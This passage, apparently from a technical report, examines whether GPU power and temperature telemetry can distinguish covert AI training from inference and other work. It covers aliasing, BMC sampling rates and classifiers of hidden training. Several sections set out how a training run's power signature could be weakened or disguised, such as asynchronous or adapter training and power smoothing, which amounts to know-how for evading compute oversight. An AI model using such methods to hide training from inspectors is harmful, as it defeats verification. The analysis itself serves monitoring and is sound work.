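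At constant power the temperature settles at T₀ + R × P. After a sudden change in power, it covers 63% of the distance to its new level in R × C seconds, the time constant. If power swings at frequency f, the temperature swings too, but by a smaller amount than it would if each change lasted. The fraction that remains is

1 / √(1 + (2πf × RC)²)

Suppose R is 0.06 degrees per watt and the time constant is 5 seconds (actual values vary with the GPU and its cooling). A steady 700 watts would keep the GPU 42 degrees above its coolant, and a lasting change of 300 watts would move the temperature by 18 degrees. But if power swings by 300 watts 0.9 times a second, the temperature would swing by only about 0.6 degrees, or 3.5% as much. A sensor that rounds to whole degrees would hide most of that swing, but it would clearly show a 30-second pause.

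Modeling a real GPU's temperature takes more than one time constant, because the chip responds within seconds while the heat sink and coolant take longer. R also changes with fan speed. Temperature is therefore a poor substitute for a power reading, but it can provide a rough check on one, because a GPU with unchanged cooling cannot draw 700 watts for several minutes and stay as cool as an idle GPU.

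A warmer chip also draws somewhat more power for the same work. *Kareus*, which compares the energy cost of small parts of a training program, leaves five seconds between measurements so that heat from one does not distort the next. On the test machine, this pause was enough to cool the GPU below 32 °C.

### Averaging and sampling a training cycle

Whether the training cycle is visible in power readings depends on both the time each reading covers and the time between readings.

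Suppose that power swings around its mean as a sine wave with frequency f, and that each reading is the average over the preceding τ seconds. The averages then form a sine wave of the same frequency, half a window late and smaller by the factor

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Kimpson and colleagues use this formula in their simulated data center. The factor is close to 1 when the window is short, because power barely changes within it. It is zero when the window contains a whole number of cycles, because the highs and lows cancel. The table shows the formula's results for a training run that repeats its cycle 0.9 times a second, with power swinging 300 watts from lowest to highest.

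| Averaging window | Share of the swing that remains | Remaining swing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 99.9% | 300 W |
| 0.1 s | 99% | 296 W |
| 0.5 s | 70% | 210 W |
| 1 s | 11% | 33 W |
| 10 s | 0% | 0 W |

The last row is exactly zero by coincidence, because ten seconds hold exactly nine of these cycles. For other frequencies near 0.9 Hz, a ten-second window leaves at most about 3.5%. A real training cycle has steeper edges than a sine wave, but the formula still holds for each of the sine waves that make up its shape, and long windows remove most of the sharp detail.

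A one-second average, like the default in-band reading on the H100, thus leaves a ripple of 33 watts. That is large enough to notice if the readings come several times a second. With only one reading a second, the ripple appears at the wrong frequency. One cycle lasts 1.11 seconds, so each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier than the one before. After ten readings the pattern starts again, and the observer sees a slow wave at 0.1 Hz. This effect is called aliasing. In general, the apparent frequency is

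|f − k × fₛ|

where fₛ is the number of readings per second and k is the whole number closest to f/fₛ. A cycle of 1.1 Hz would also appear at 0.1 Hz, so the observer cannot work backward from the slow wave to the true rhythm. Small changes in the rhythm also look bigger than they are. If the run slows by 1%, from 0.9 to 0.891 Hz, the apparent frequency rises by 9%, from 0.1 to 0.109 Hz.

Aliasing can occur at any link in a chain of devices. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) distinguishes the interval at which a sensor updates from the interval at which a program observes the updates. A BMC adds at least one more interval, between itself and its Redfish client. If any of these intervals is longer than half a training cycle, the readings lose the cycle's true period, even if all the other intervals are short.

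Fast sampling alone does not prevent the problem. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) examined a controller that samples power almost 2,000 times a second. A load that alternated at nearly the same rate caused a 12% error in the measured energy. The usual remedy is a filter in front of the sampler that removes power swings too fast for the sampler to follow. A filter suited to slow readings would also remove the training cycle, but it would not create a false one.

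### What ten-second polling still shows

Many monitoring systems read GPUs far less often than once a second. Omnia, for example, reads them every ten seconds by default. Readings that far apart don't show the training cycle, but they still show several slower features.

Infrequent readings can still give a good estimate of average power. Suppose a GPU alternates evenly between 650 and 350 watts, and an observer takes an instantaneous reading every ten seconds. If the cycle repeated at exactly 0.9 Hz, every reading would fall at the same point in it, and the observer might see 650 watts each time although the average was 500. In a real run the length of the cycle varies a little, so the readings soon fall at different points. An hour provides 360 readings, and the random error of their mean would be about 150/√360, or 8 watts, which is less than the sensor's own error of 25 watts. An energy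 counter would avoid the random error.

Long pauses are also visible. If a run stops for 30 seconds to save its weights or recover from a fault, about three consecutive readings will be low. A four-second pause has a 40% chance of falling on an instantaneous reading, so one such pause is easy to miss, but regular pauses would show up over a day. The start and end of a job are clear to within ten seconds, which is a negligible error for a run that lasts weeks.

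Hackenberg and colleagues recorded server power once a second from BMCs in a Dresden cluster during Linpack, a standard supercomputer test that solves a large system of equations. The readings showed power falling repeatedly when the processors had to wait a long time for one another, but they had too little detail to separate calculation from communication within a four-second stretch.

### HDEEM, a BMC that records power 1,000 times a second

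Hackenberg and colleagues wanted those details, so they designed a faster system with the computer maker Bull. High Definition Energy Efficiency Monitoring (HDEEM) adds a configurable chip to each server blade (a thin server that slides into a shared enclosure) and connects the chip to the existing BMC. An analog filter removes fast swings in the blade's total power, the chip measures the result about 8,000 times a second, and a digital filter reduces the stream to 1,000 values a second. Separate sensors for the processors and memory provide 100 values a second.

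At 1,000 readings a second, each cycle of training at 0.9 Hz would span more than 1,100 readings. The prototype could distinguish high from low load when the two alternated every few milliseconds. It also recorded the power drawn by a parallel scientific program whose processors calculate and communicate in step, and power dropped during the communication phases. Synchronous training produces the same kind of pattern, although this program ran on ordinary processors.

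HDEEM went into regular use. According to TU Dresden's *Measure Energy Consumption*, the BMC stores up to eight hours of readings, and the blade measurements are accurate to 2%. The teaching material *HPC HW POWER MONITORING* lists HDEEM as a feature of Bull's commercial Sequana machines. HDEEM confirms on commercial hardware that slow readings are a design choice, as Arm and Insyde's simulated prototype had suggested.

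HDEEM provides limited evidence about AI servers for two reasons. First, its designers chose PCIe for the detailed data because the BMC's network port was slower, and data that leaves through the host can be falsified there. The network port should still be fast enough, since 1,000 readings a second, at an assumed eight bytes each, come to 64,000 bits a second, less than 1% of the capacity of even a 10-megabit connection. Second, HDEEM covers limited hardware. On TU Dresden's GPU blades, the power sensors supplied only one reading a second, with lower accuracy.

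## Power patterns of training and of other work

A GPU's power draw varies with the kind of calculation it is doing. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs repeat the same sequence of calculations for weeks, so their combined power rises and falls regularly. A chatbot service can keep its GPUs just as busy, but each server handles a different mix of requests, so rises in power on some servers coincide with falls on others. Most of the evidence comes from engineers concerned with electricity supply, who measured power in-band or at the rack. Their results apply to a BMC only where its slower readings would show the same patterns.

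### Why arithmetic draws more power than waiting

A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch. A standard approximation of its power is

P ≈ P₀ + α × C × V² × f

P₀ is the power the chip draws while idle, V is its voltage and f its clock frequency. C is the capacitance of its circuits, which determines how much charge it takes to switch them, and α is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle. Multiplying matrices on the tensor cores makes α large. When the cores wait for data, α falls, which lowers power within milliseconds.

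How often the cores wait depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a GPU performs for each byte it fetches from memory. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can fetch only about 3.35 trillion bytes, so it needs roughly 300 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores fully occupied. Each model weight takes up two bytes in this format, and each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight. The intensity, in operations per byte, is therefore about equal to the number of tokens the GPU processes at once. Processing 2,000 tokens at once, as in training or reading a long prompt, keeps the tensor cores busy. When the GPU generates the next word for 30 users, it processes only 30 tokens at once, so the tensor cores spend most of their time waiting for memory.

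In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs. They found that the power limit made little difference to the speed of matrix multiplications with an intensity below about 1,500, presumably because these draw less power than the limit allows. The limit also made little difference to communication between GPUs.

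### The phases of one training iteration

The forward and backward passes draw the most power because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. Patel, Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft fine-tuned three language models on a server with eight A100 GPUs and read each GPU's power in-band every 100 milliseconds (*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, 2024). One iteration of RoBERTa, the smallest model, lasted about a second. Power dipped slightly halfway through, between the forward and backward passes, and dropped further at the end, when the GPUs synchronized.

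The depth of the final drop varied widely between models. Power fell to 75% of the GPU's thermal design power (TDP), the sustained draw that its cooling is built for, with RoBERTa, to 50% with GPT-NeoX, and to 20%, the idle level, with Flan-T5. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply, gives a drop of 80% within milliseconds for an H100, which is 560 watts on a 700-watt GPU.

Much of the variation probably comes from how well the software overlaps communication with calculation. A GPU can send the gradients for one layer while it calculates those for the next, so its power drops only when it runs out of calculations and has to wait. Idle GPUs are expensive, so developers have good reason to shorten these waits, and better software could weaken the pattern even if nobody intends to hide it. It has not removed the pattern so far. Most jobs that divide the data among GPUs still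 have a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025).

The optimizer update reads the weights, the gradients and some running averages from memory, adjusts them and writes them back. It does little arithmetic per byte, so it draws less power than the forward and backward passes. It is also short, since even reading and rewriting all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory would take only about 50 milliseconds. If a BMC received a reading every 150 milliseconds, its readings would rarely show the update separately from the gradient exchange, and the two would appear as a single dip. The readings would probably also miss RoBERTa's small mid-iteration dip but should show the larger one.

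Very short peaks are less informative. A GPU can exceed its TDP for about 50 milliseconds as long as its average over a second stays within the limit, and Choukse and colleagues observed such peaks when the load jumped. Patel and colleagues also saw peaks above TDP during inference, so a high value in the peak-power field that some BMCs report would not indicate training.

### Thousands of GPUs in step

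Every GPU in a training job has to wait for the slowest one, so their power draw tends to dip at the same time. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, published the power trace of a large production training job on racks of DGX H100 servers. The power draw of GPUs in such jobs can swing from near TDP to near idle. Depending on the size of the job, this can happen more than once a second or only once every few tens of seconds. In extreme cases, a data center's total power can swing by tens of megawatts. The figure from *EasyRider* gives a similar result, since 50,000 GPUs each dropping by 560 watts at once would lower the total by 28 megawatts.

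Most of the variation in the production trace lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles lasting from a third of a second to five seconds. A BMC that takes a reading every 150 milliseconds can in principle follow cycles up to 3.3 Hz, so it would barely cover this range. With one reading a second, the limit is 0.5 Hz, and most of the range would be lost or appear at a false frequency.

The trace is useful because few like it are public. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) modeled the power of the newest data centers because it had no measurements from them, although it cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) lists many studies of the effects of such oscillations, many of them simulations.

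*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* covers jobs run at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, on servers with four H100 GPUs each. The team took in-band readings every 0.1 seconds and added up the power of all the GPUs and CPUs in a job. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 70B on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers. Power fluctuated with each training step, and the fluctuations were more pronounced when the job used more servers.

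The standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers' power rises and falls together. If each server's power had varied independently, going from 2 to 16 servers would have raised the standard deviation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, instead of 8. The comparison is rough because the standard deviation also includes slower changes, such as pauses in training to evaluate the model.

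Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks on different GPUs and racks were a few milliseconds apart even in synchronous training. This offset is negligible for a one-second cycle but can blur faster ripples. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that training can produce ripples of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power phase of the slower cycle. These ripples are too fast to capture at any BMC interval in NVIDIA's public documents.

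An observer who adds up readings from many BMCs faces a larger alignment problem. If the BMCs timestamp their readings only to the nearest second, as in NVIDIA's DGX B300 example, two readings with the same timestamp could come from opposite phases of a one-second cycle. The sum could then look smooth even though the cluster's actual power was swinging.

Rack meters can also miss the cycle. The power supplies in Meta's racks report one-second averages, which the monitoring system records every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues found their monitoring too slow to automatically detect the power dips during training.

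Some waits show up in the power readings of individual GPUs but partly cancel out in the total. Developers often split a large model so that different GPUs hold different layers and pass each batch from one to the next. GPUs with the last layers wait at the start of an iteration, and those with the first layers wait near the end. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) lists these "pipeline bubbles" and slow GPUs that hold up the rest among the causes of rapid power oscillations in large jobs. Readings from each GPU would show which ones were waiting, unlike a meter for the whole building.

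### Start-up, evaluation and checkpoints

Training also has slower features, which a BMC can record more easily. In the Llama-2 runs, power rose for about three minutes while the program loaded the model and prepared the data. The program then paused every 48 training steps to evaluate the model. A job that trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 16 servers drew between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, with especially large swings during evaluation, when the model generated test images. By the laboratory's figures, 16 idle servers would have drawn about 6.7 kilowatts.

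Start-up and evaluation take up a larger share of these benchmark runs than they would of a longer training run. The 16-server Llama-2 run lasted about 1,800 seconds, but the passes through the training data apparently took only about 900. In a run that lasts weeks, the initial loading would take a tiny fraction of the time, although evaluations would continue.

Training also pauses when the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, to storage, and when hardware fails and the job has to restart from the last checkpoint. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, a 2026 study, collected power readings every five seconds from pretraining and fine-tuning jobs on 8 to 32 H200 GPUs. To find the power of training itself, it averaged only the highest 10% of readings, because the others could include evaluations and checkpoints.

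A pause on one server is weak evidence of training, since many programs pause to save files or wait for data. If thousands of GPUs pause within a few seconds of one another and then return to the same power level, they are probably running one large job. But that job could be a scientific simulation, which also pauses to save its progress.

### How inference differs

GPU power jumps when a language model processes a prompt, then settles at a lower level while the model generates the answer. Patel and colleagues saw this pattern in all five models they tested on A100s, using a constant stream of requests and in-band power readings. Longer prompts raised the peak, while longer answers only extended the lower phase.

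GPU utilization did not follow these changes. During prompt processing in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, power had a correlation of −0.07 with GPU utilization and 0.84 with tensor-core activity. Even if NVIDIA offered an out-of-band utilization reading, it would therefore have been a poor indicator of the power phases in this test.

On a busy server, the two phases overlap because different users' requests are at different stages. When the Colorado laboratory served Llama-3 70B from one four-GPU server, power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 prompts per second, with occasional sudden drops. That level was about 80% of the combined rating of the server's GPUs and CPUs. The Stable Diffusion training run peaked at 3 kilowatts per server, so a high average reading does not rule out inference.

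Some services process prompts and generate tokens on separate GPUs. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that power stayed flat on the token-generating GPUs in such a setup, using NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Models that activate only some of their parts for each token stayed below the power ceiling while generating tokens. A BMC in a server that only generates tokens would record nearly constant power, without spikes from prompts.

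The contrast with training is clearest when many servers are combined, because users do not send their prompts in unison. In August 2023, Patel, Choukse and colleagues, in *POLCA* (2023), proposed using this difference to install more inference servers than a data center's power budget would normally allow. Their later paper compared production clusters at a large cloud provider:

| | Training cluster | Inference cluster |
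|---|---|---|
| Highest power, as a share of the budget | 97% | 79% |
| Largest jump within 2 seconds, as a share of the budget | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with smaller short-term changes |

The unused power was therefore about 3% in training and 21% in inference. These figures predate the H100 clusters that Choukse and colleagues measured, so the unused power in a current data center could differ. But the physical cause of the difference in short-term swings still applies.

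These production figures come from out-of-band readings, in which a controller for each row of racks reported the row's total power every two seconds. Some of the swings "every few seconds" may result from aliasing at that interval. The size of the jumps is more reliable, since power must have changed by at least that much between two readings, unless the meter was wrong.

The team's table of monitoring methods lists intervals of five seconds or more for GPU readings over SMBus and one to five seconds for server readings through a BMC. NVIDIA's current controllers appear to be much faster, judging by the 150-millisecond interval.

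Demand for inference also follows users' daily habits, a pattern that can be visible even in hourly energy readings. Training doesn't need to slow down at night. But a flat daily profile is weak evidence of training, because an operator may fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as summarizing a large archive, and a service with users around the world may have no clear nightly dip.

### What average power leaves out

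An observer who gets only one reading a minute has to compare training with other work by power level. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports such readings for a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory, taken by meters in the rack's power distribution units. A BMC that can read its server's total power should be able to repeat the measurement, because it can easily take one reading a minute.

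| Work | Median server power | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | Not given |
| Image classifier, 512 images per batch | 4.68 kW | 36% |
| Image classifier, 4,096 images per batch | 6.26 kW | 77% |
| Fine-tuning with Llama2-13b | 7.92 kW | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 100% |
| GPU and CPU stress test | 8.43 kW | 100% |

The language-model job and the GPU stress test, which repeatedly multiplies matrices without training anything, differ by 50 watts, or less than 1%. The two image-classifier jobs differ by 1.6 kilowatts, although both are training. No power threshold would separate the training jobs in this list from the other work.

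The image-classifier jobs also show that similar amounts of computation can use very different amounts of energy. Both jobs trained the same model on the same images for 200 rounds, so they needed about the same arithmetic. The small-batch job took 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours, while the large-batch job took five hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) found distinct power signatures for convolutional networks, such as the image classifier, and transformers, the type of model behind language models. An observer who already knows that a server is training might therefore learn something about the model from its power use. The result doesn't help show that a server is training, because a power level that fits a convolutional network could also fit a busy inference server.

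### Scientific computing, rendering, mining and idle machines

Scientific computing is probably the hardest workload to tell apart from training. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling. As of April 2026, he had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power readings.

A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns them to different processors. Each processor calculates a short step forward in time, exchanges the values at the edges of its block with its neighbors, and repeats. The work therefore alternates between calculation and communication, as training does. Hackenberg and colleagues used their fast BMC to record power dips of this kind in a scientific program running on ordinary processors.

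Other work can also match the power level of training. In the Colorado laboratory, the GPU version of the Linpack test reached an average peak of 696 watts on H100s rated at 700. The rhythm may still differ. Some simulations take many steps a second, which a BMC would record as constant power, and they exchange only the values at the edges of their blocks rather than gradients for a whole model. But a simulation with one-second steps could look very similar to training.

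GPUs rendering a film or animation can usually work on separate images independently. Complex images take longer than simple ones, so power should change irregularly and at different times on different machines. Cryptocurrency mining should draw steadier power, because each GPU tries one guess after another at a numerical puzzle and hardly needs to communicate with other GPUs, so it has no regular wait for a group of machines to finish. Its power level depends on whether the puzzle mainly requires arithmetic or memory access. Mining could be confused with a training run whose iterations are too short for the sensor to distinguish, since both would appear flat.

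Idle GPUs are easy to recognize. The Colorado team measured 72.5 watts on an idle H100, with a standard deviation of 0.1 watts. Training with deep dips in power may briefly approach this level but doesn't stay there.

### Training without a clear rhythm

Fine-tuning can also show the pattern. The Llama-2 runs in Colorado had clear power swings, and they were fine-tuning runs that trained small adapters with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. However, the set-up favored these swings. The software divided the original model among the GPUs and moved data between the GPUs and the servers' main memory at each step, which created waits that not every adapter job would have.

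If each GPU can hold a complete copy of the model, the GPUs need to exchange gradients only for the adapter. In 16-bit numbers, the gradients for all 70 billion weights would take up 140 gigabytes, while those for an adapter a thousandth of that size would take up 0.14 gigabytes. The dip in power could then become too short for a BMC to detect. Training an adapter on a single GPU involves no exchange. The optimizer also has few weights to update, so almost nothing would interrupt the forward and backward passes.

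A reinforcement learning job that spends 80 seconds generating answers for every 20 seconds updating the model looks like inference four-fifths of the time. Generation with large batches can draw nearly as much power as training, so the change between the two stages may also be hard to see. Another possible clue is a slower decline in power towards the end of each round, because short answers to a fixed set of prompts finish first and leave fewer for the GPU to work on. In the Colorado tests with fixed sets of prompts, power either held steady or declined over the course of the job. Repeated declines, each followed by a burst of training, would be recognizable, but only in systems that wait for every answer before updating the model. Other systems generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs, so most of the machines would never show the training cycle.

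In asynchronous training, each worker sends its changes when it is ready instead of waiting for the others. Choukse and colleagues note that this avoids synchronized power swings but can reduce the model's accuracy or make training less stable. The combined power would be smoother, but each GPU could still have its own cycle. A BMC can read individual GPUs, which gives it an advantage here over a meter at the building's power supply.

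Training spread over distant sites could still show the pattern within each site. Some methods let every site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. At one second per step and 500 steps between exchanges, the power draw of the GPUs at each site would still dip in unison every second, and the GPUs might pause for longer about every eight minutes. Ten-second polling would catch that longer pause if it lasted long enough. Each site would look like a smaller training run, and an observer would have to compare the timing of the longer pauses to link the sites.

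The regular power swings of a conventional synchronous run can also disappear for reasons unrelated to inspection. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the utility Southern Company limits power oscillations at a facility's grid connection to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A 28-megawatt swing near 1 Hz would probably exceed that limit, so operators have a legitimate reason to smooth the power draw of large training runs. Meta's smoothing software eliminated the training pulses on one of its clusters.

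## Classifying the work of a single GPU or server

An inspector cannot study the power curves of thousands of GPUs by eye, but a classifier could sort them automatically. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign new readings to categories such as training and inference. The study closest to this task, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reported 98.2% accuracy. However, NVIDIA's public documents show a BMC reporting only two of the nine quantities that study's classifier used.

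### From readings to a decision

The observer first splits the readings into windows of a fixed length, such as 30 seconds. With nine sensors each read once a second, a 30-second window contains 270 readings.

The next step summarizes these numbers as features, such as the average power or the number of sharp rises. Features make windows comparable and remove details that differ between runs of the same program.

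The observer then fits a classifier to windows whose correct label is known. Several of the studies below got their best results from a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether average power is above 400 watts. Fitting builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples, so the trees make different mistakes. Combining their results gives a probability that the window shows training.

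Finally, the observer chooses a threshold for that probability. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, the share of real training that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would choose a low threshold, while a cloud provider that does not want to accuse honest customers would choose a higher one.

The classifier has to be tested on runs that were not used to fit it. Neighboring windows from one run are nearly identical, so a classifier fitted to some of them can label the others correctly even if it cannot recognize training in a new run.

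### Earlier classifiers on shared clusters

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides 3,430 labeled jobs from a cluster of servers with two V100 GPUs each. The jobs come from the larger *MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), whose intended uses include identifying violations of a data center's policies. Each example covers about 60 seconds, with nine readings a second of seven measurements of the kind NVML provides in-band: GPU and memory utilization, free and used memory, GPU and memory temperature, and power. The task is to identify which of 26 neural networks was running.

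A random forest did best, correctly classifying 93% of windows from the middle of a job and about 90% from random points, but no more than 83% from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that programs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data. In the best test, the forest's input was just 28 numbers measuring how much each sensor varied and how each pair of sensors varied together. In a separate analysis with another type of classifier, the variance of power was among the three most useful of these numbers.

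All the labeled jobs were AI training, so the study shows that readings can reveal which network a GPU is training, but it doesn't test whether they can distinguish training from other work. The 93% may also be a little high. The test set contains almost exactly a fifth of the GPU recordings, which suggests that the team divided the data by recording and not by job. If so, recordings from two GPUs working on the same job could have ended up in different sets, one in the training set and the other in the test set.

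Another precedent used readings from real BMCs. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) describes the monitoring of Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 GPUs in 4,626 servers. The servers' BMCs ran OpenBMC and sent power and temperature readings over a separate management network once a second. The system produced 460,000 readings a second, which arrived 4.1 seconds late on average, and a year of them took up 8.5 terabytes compressed. Collecting them did not slow down the programs on Summit. Frequent out-of-band collection is therefore practical even on a very large cluster.

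Each reading was a snapshot lasting half a millisecond, and it received its timestamp only at the collection point, up to five seconds later. The BMCs had no energy counter. Shin and colleagues found that the sum of the servers' ten-second averages differed from the main switchboard meter readings by 11% on average, although the swings in power had the same timing and size.

*Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) used this stream to classify Summit's jobs by power alone. The team averaged each server's power over ten seconds, then averaged across all the servers in a job. They described each job with 186 features, including the mean power in each quarter of the job and the number of rises and falls of various sizes, from 25 to 3,000 watts. A clustering program then grouped jobs whose power curves had similar shapes.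 The team left out groups that were too small or too mixed, which left 119 groups containing about 60,000 of the 200,000 jobs.

A classifier trained on these groups assigned jobs to the right one 93% of the time with 17 groups and 86% of the time with all 119. A second version could also label a job "unknown" when it was far from every group, and it recognized unfamiliar jobs with over 85% accuracy. That option would be valuable to an inspector, because a classifier without it would assign every new program to one of the existing groups.

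Nobody had labeled the jobs by program, however, so the accuracy figures show how consistently the classifier could reproduce groups that the team had derived from the same features. The broader categories also mixed fields. Most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs were in the compute-intensive, high-power category. *Minos* (2026) likewise groups GPU programs by behavior, to predict their power and speed. Its power predictions had a mean error of 4% across 18 programs from science, graph analysis and machine learning. A grouping can evidently help manage power without matching the categories in a rule on AI training.

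Covert cryptocurrency mining is a closer parallel in one respect, because the miner wants to hide heavy computation on someone else's machine. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 in-band hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title) ten times a second on the main processors of two laptops. They compared 11 kinds of mining with 11 other tasks, including 3D rendering, video calls and a molecular simulation. Five seconds of readings were enough for near-perfect classification.

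Mining is probably easier to recognize than training, because a miner repeats one short algorithm indefinitely. The counters also recorded details such as failed cache lookups, which are far more specific than power. Gangwal and colleagues assumed that a miner would not slow down to avoid detection, because that would reduce profit. A company or government with a secret training run might accept the slowdown.

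### Nine counters on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari tested three consumer GPUs and six data-center models, from the A100 to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. They read nine NVML counters once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor blocks and the memory, and PCIe traffic in each direction. The data set contains 1,404 runs.

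| Kind of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 180 |
| Training with a copy of the model on each GPU | 72 |
| Training of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, divided among GPUs | 152 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 42 |
| Training disguised as other work | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing, mining, rendering, idle GPUs and other work | 185 |

The runs total about 117 GPU-hours but took only about 65 hours of elapsed time, because some used several GPUs at once. The average run lasted less than three minutes, so start-up makes up an unusually large share of the data, as in the Colorado benchmarks.

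### The features

The program computes 166 features for each window. Of these, 117 are basic statistics, 13 for each counter.

Some measurements describe levels, such as average power or peak memory use. Levels alone often fail to distinguish training from busy inference. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar problem with arithmetic intensity. They ran 286 inference configurations on an H100, and 101 had an arithmetic intensity within the range typical of training.

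Other features describe variability. One is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a GPU draws 650 watts half the time and 350 watts the other half, the standard deviation is 150 watts and the mean is 500, so the coefficient is 0.3. The coefficient is close to zero for a GPU that generates text at constant power.

Autocorrelation measures how closely a series resembles itself k seconds later:

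r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the reading at second t and x̄ is the average over the window. The result is strongly positive if a pattern repeats every k seconds. The program calculates it for power, GPU utilization and memory, with k set to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

Later versions of the classifier added cumulative energy. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is hard to disguise because the backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. But an outside observer does not know how many tokens a GPU has processed, and an inference server that handles three times as many tokens could use about as much energy as the training run. Within a single window, cumulative energy is average power multiplied by the window's length, so it adds information only over longer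 periods.

The correlation between power and memory use shows whether the two rise and fall together. A training program often reserves its memory early and keeps it while power swings, whereas some inference programs take more memory as requests arrive. Two other features measure how much memory use grew in the first 30 seconds and how long it took to level off. An observer who starts watching mid-run cannot calculate these two features.

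### Why one reading a second was enough

The classifier worked even though its readings were too slow to follow a one-second training cycle, because most of its features can be computed without knowing the cycle's true frequency.

Slow sampling scrambles the order of high and low readings but does not reduce their spread. If power follows a sine wave that swings 300 watts from trough to peak 0.9 times a second, instantaneous readings have a standard deviation of about 106 watts, whether they come once a second or ten times. Averaging each reading over one second cuts the standard deviation to about 12 watts, so whether readings are instantaneous or averaged can matter more than how often they are taken.

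Aliasing can also be useful. The false ten-second rhythm of a 0.9 Hz cycle produces a strong autocorrelation at a lag of ten seconds. The classifier can learn that such patterns are typical of training, even if it doesn't identify the real cycle.

Accuracy varied little with window length, which suggests that rhythm played a small part in the results. It was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. A five-second window contains only five readings, too few to show much of a rhythm, so most of the information probably came from levels, variability and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari did not test how much accuracy would improve with more frequent readings and list this as future work.

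### Results on ordinary work

The main result comes from a random forest of 400 trees applied to 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds. The forest had a recall of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Two simpler methods were less accurate, at 96.2% and 89.8%, which suggests that combinations of features matter as well as single features.

The paper presents the 98.2% accuracy as a result for undisguised work. But the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones. Results for undisguised work alone come from other tests.

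| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New runs on known GPU models, ordinary work only | 100% |
| Programs the classifier had never seen, ordinary work only | 97.6% on average |
| A GPU model the classifier had never seen, after fitting on the other eight | 100% on eight models, at least 99.4% on the B200 |
| A data-center GPU, after fitting on one other data-center model | Above 90% |
| A data-center GPU, after fitting on one consumer model | Often below 50% |

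The 97.6% figure is the best guide to what an inspector could expect, because a real data center will run programs that are not in any collection of examples. The test on new GPU models, which gave near-perfect results, was easier than it looks because the classifier had probably been trained on many of the same programs running on other GPUs. Still, the results show that an inspector may not need to collect new examples for every GPU model if the collection already covers a variety of hardware.

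The tests leave out two kinds of work that are common in large data centers. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not include inference services with many simultaneous users. They also used only single machines, so none of the 65 scientific runs was a large simulation in which servers wait for one another. Such simulations can closely resemble training, so the measured false-alarm rate may be too low.

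### Profilers and their cost

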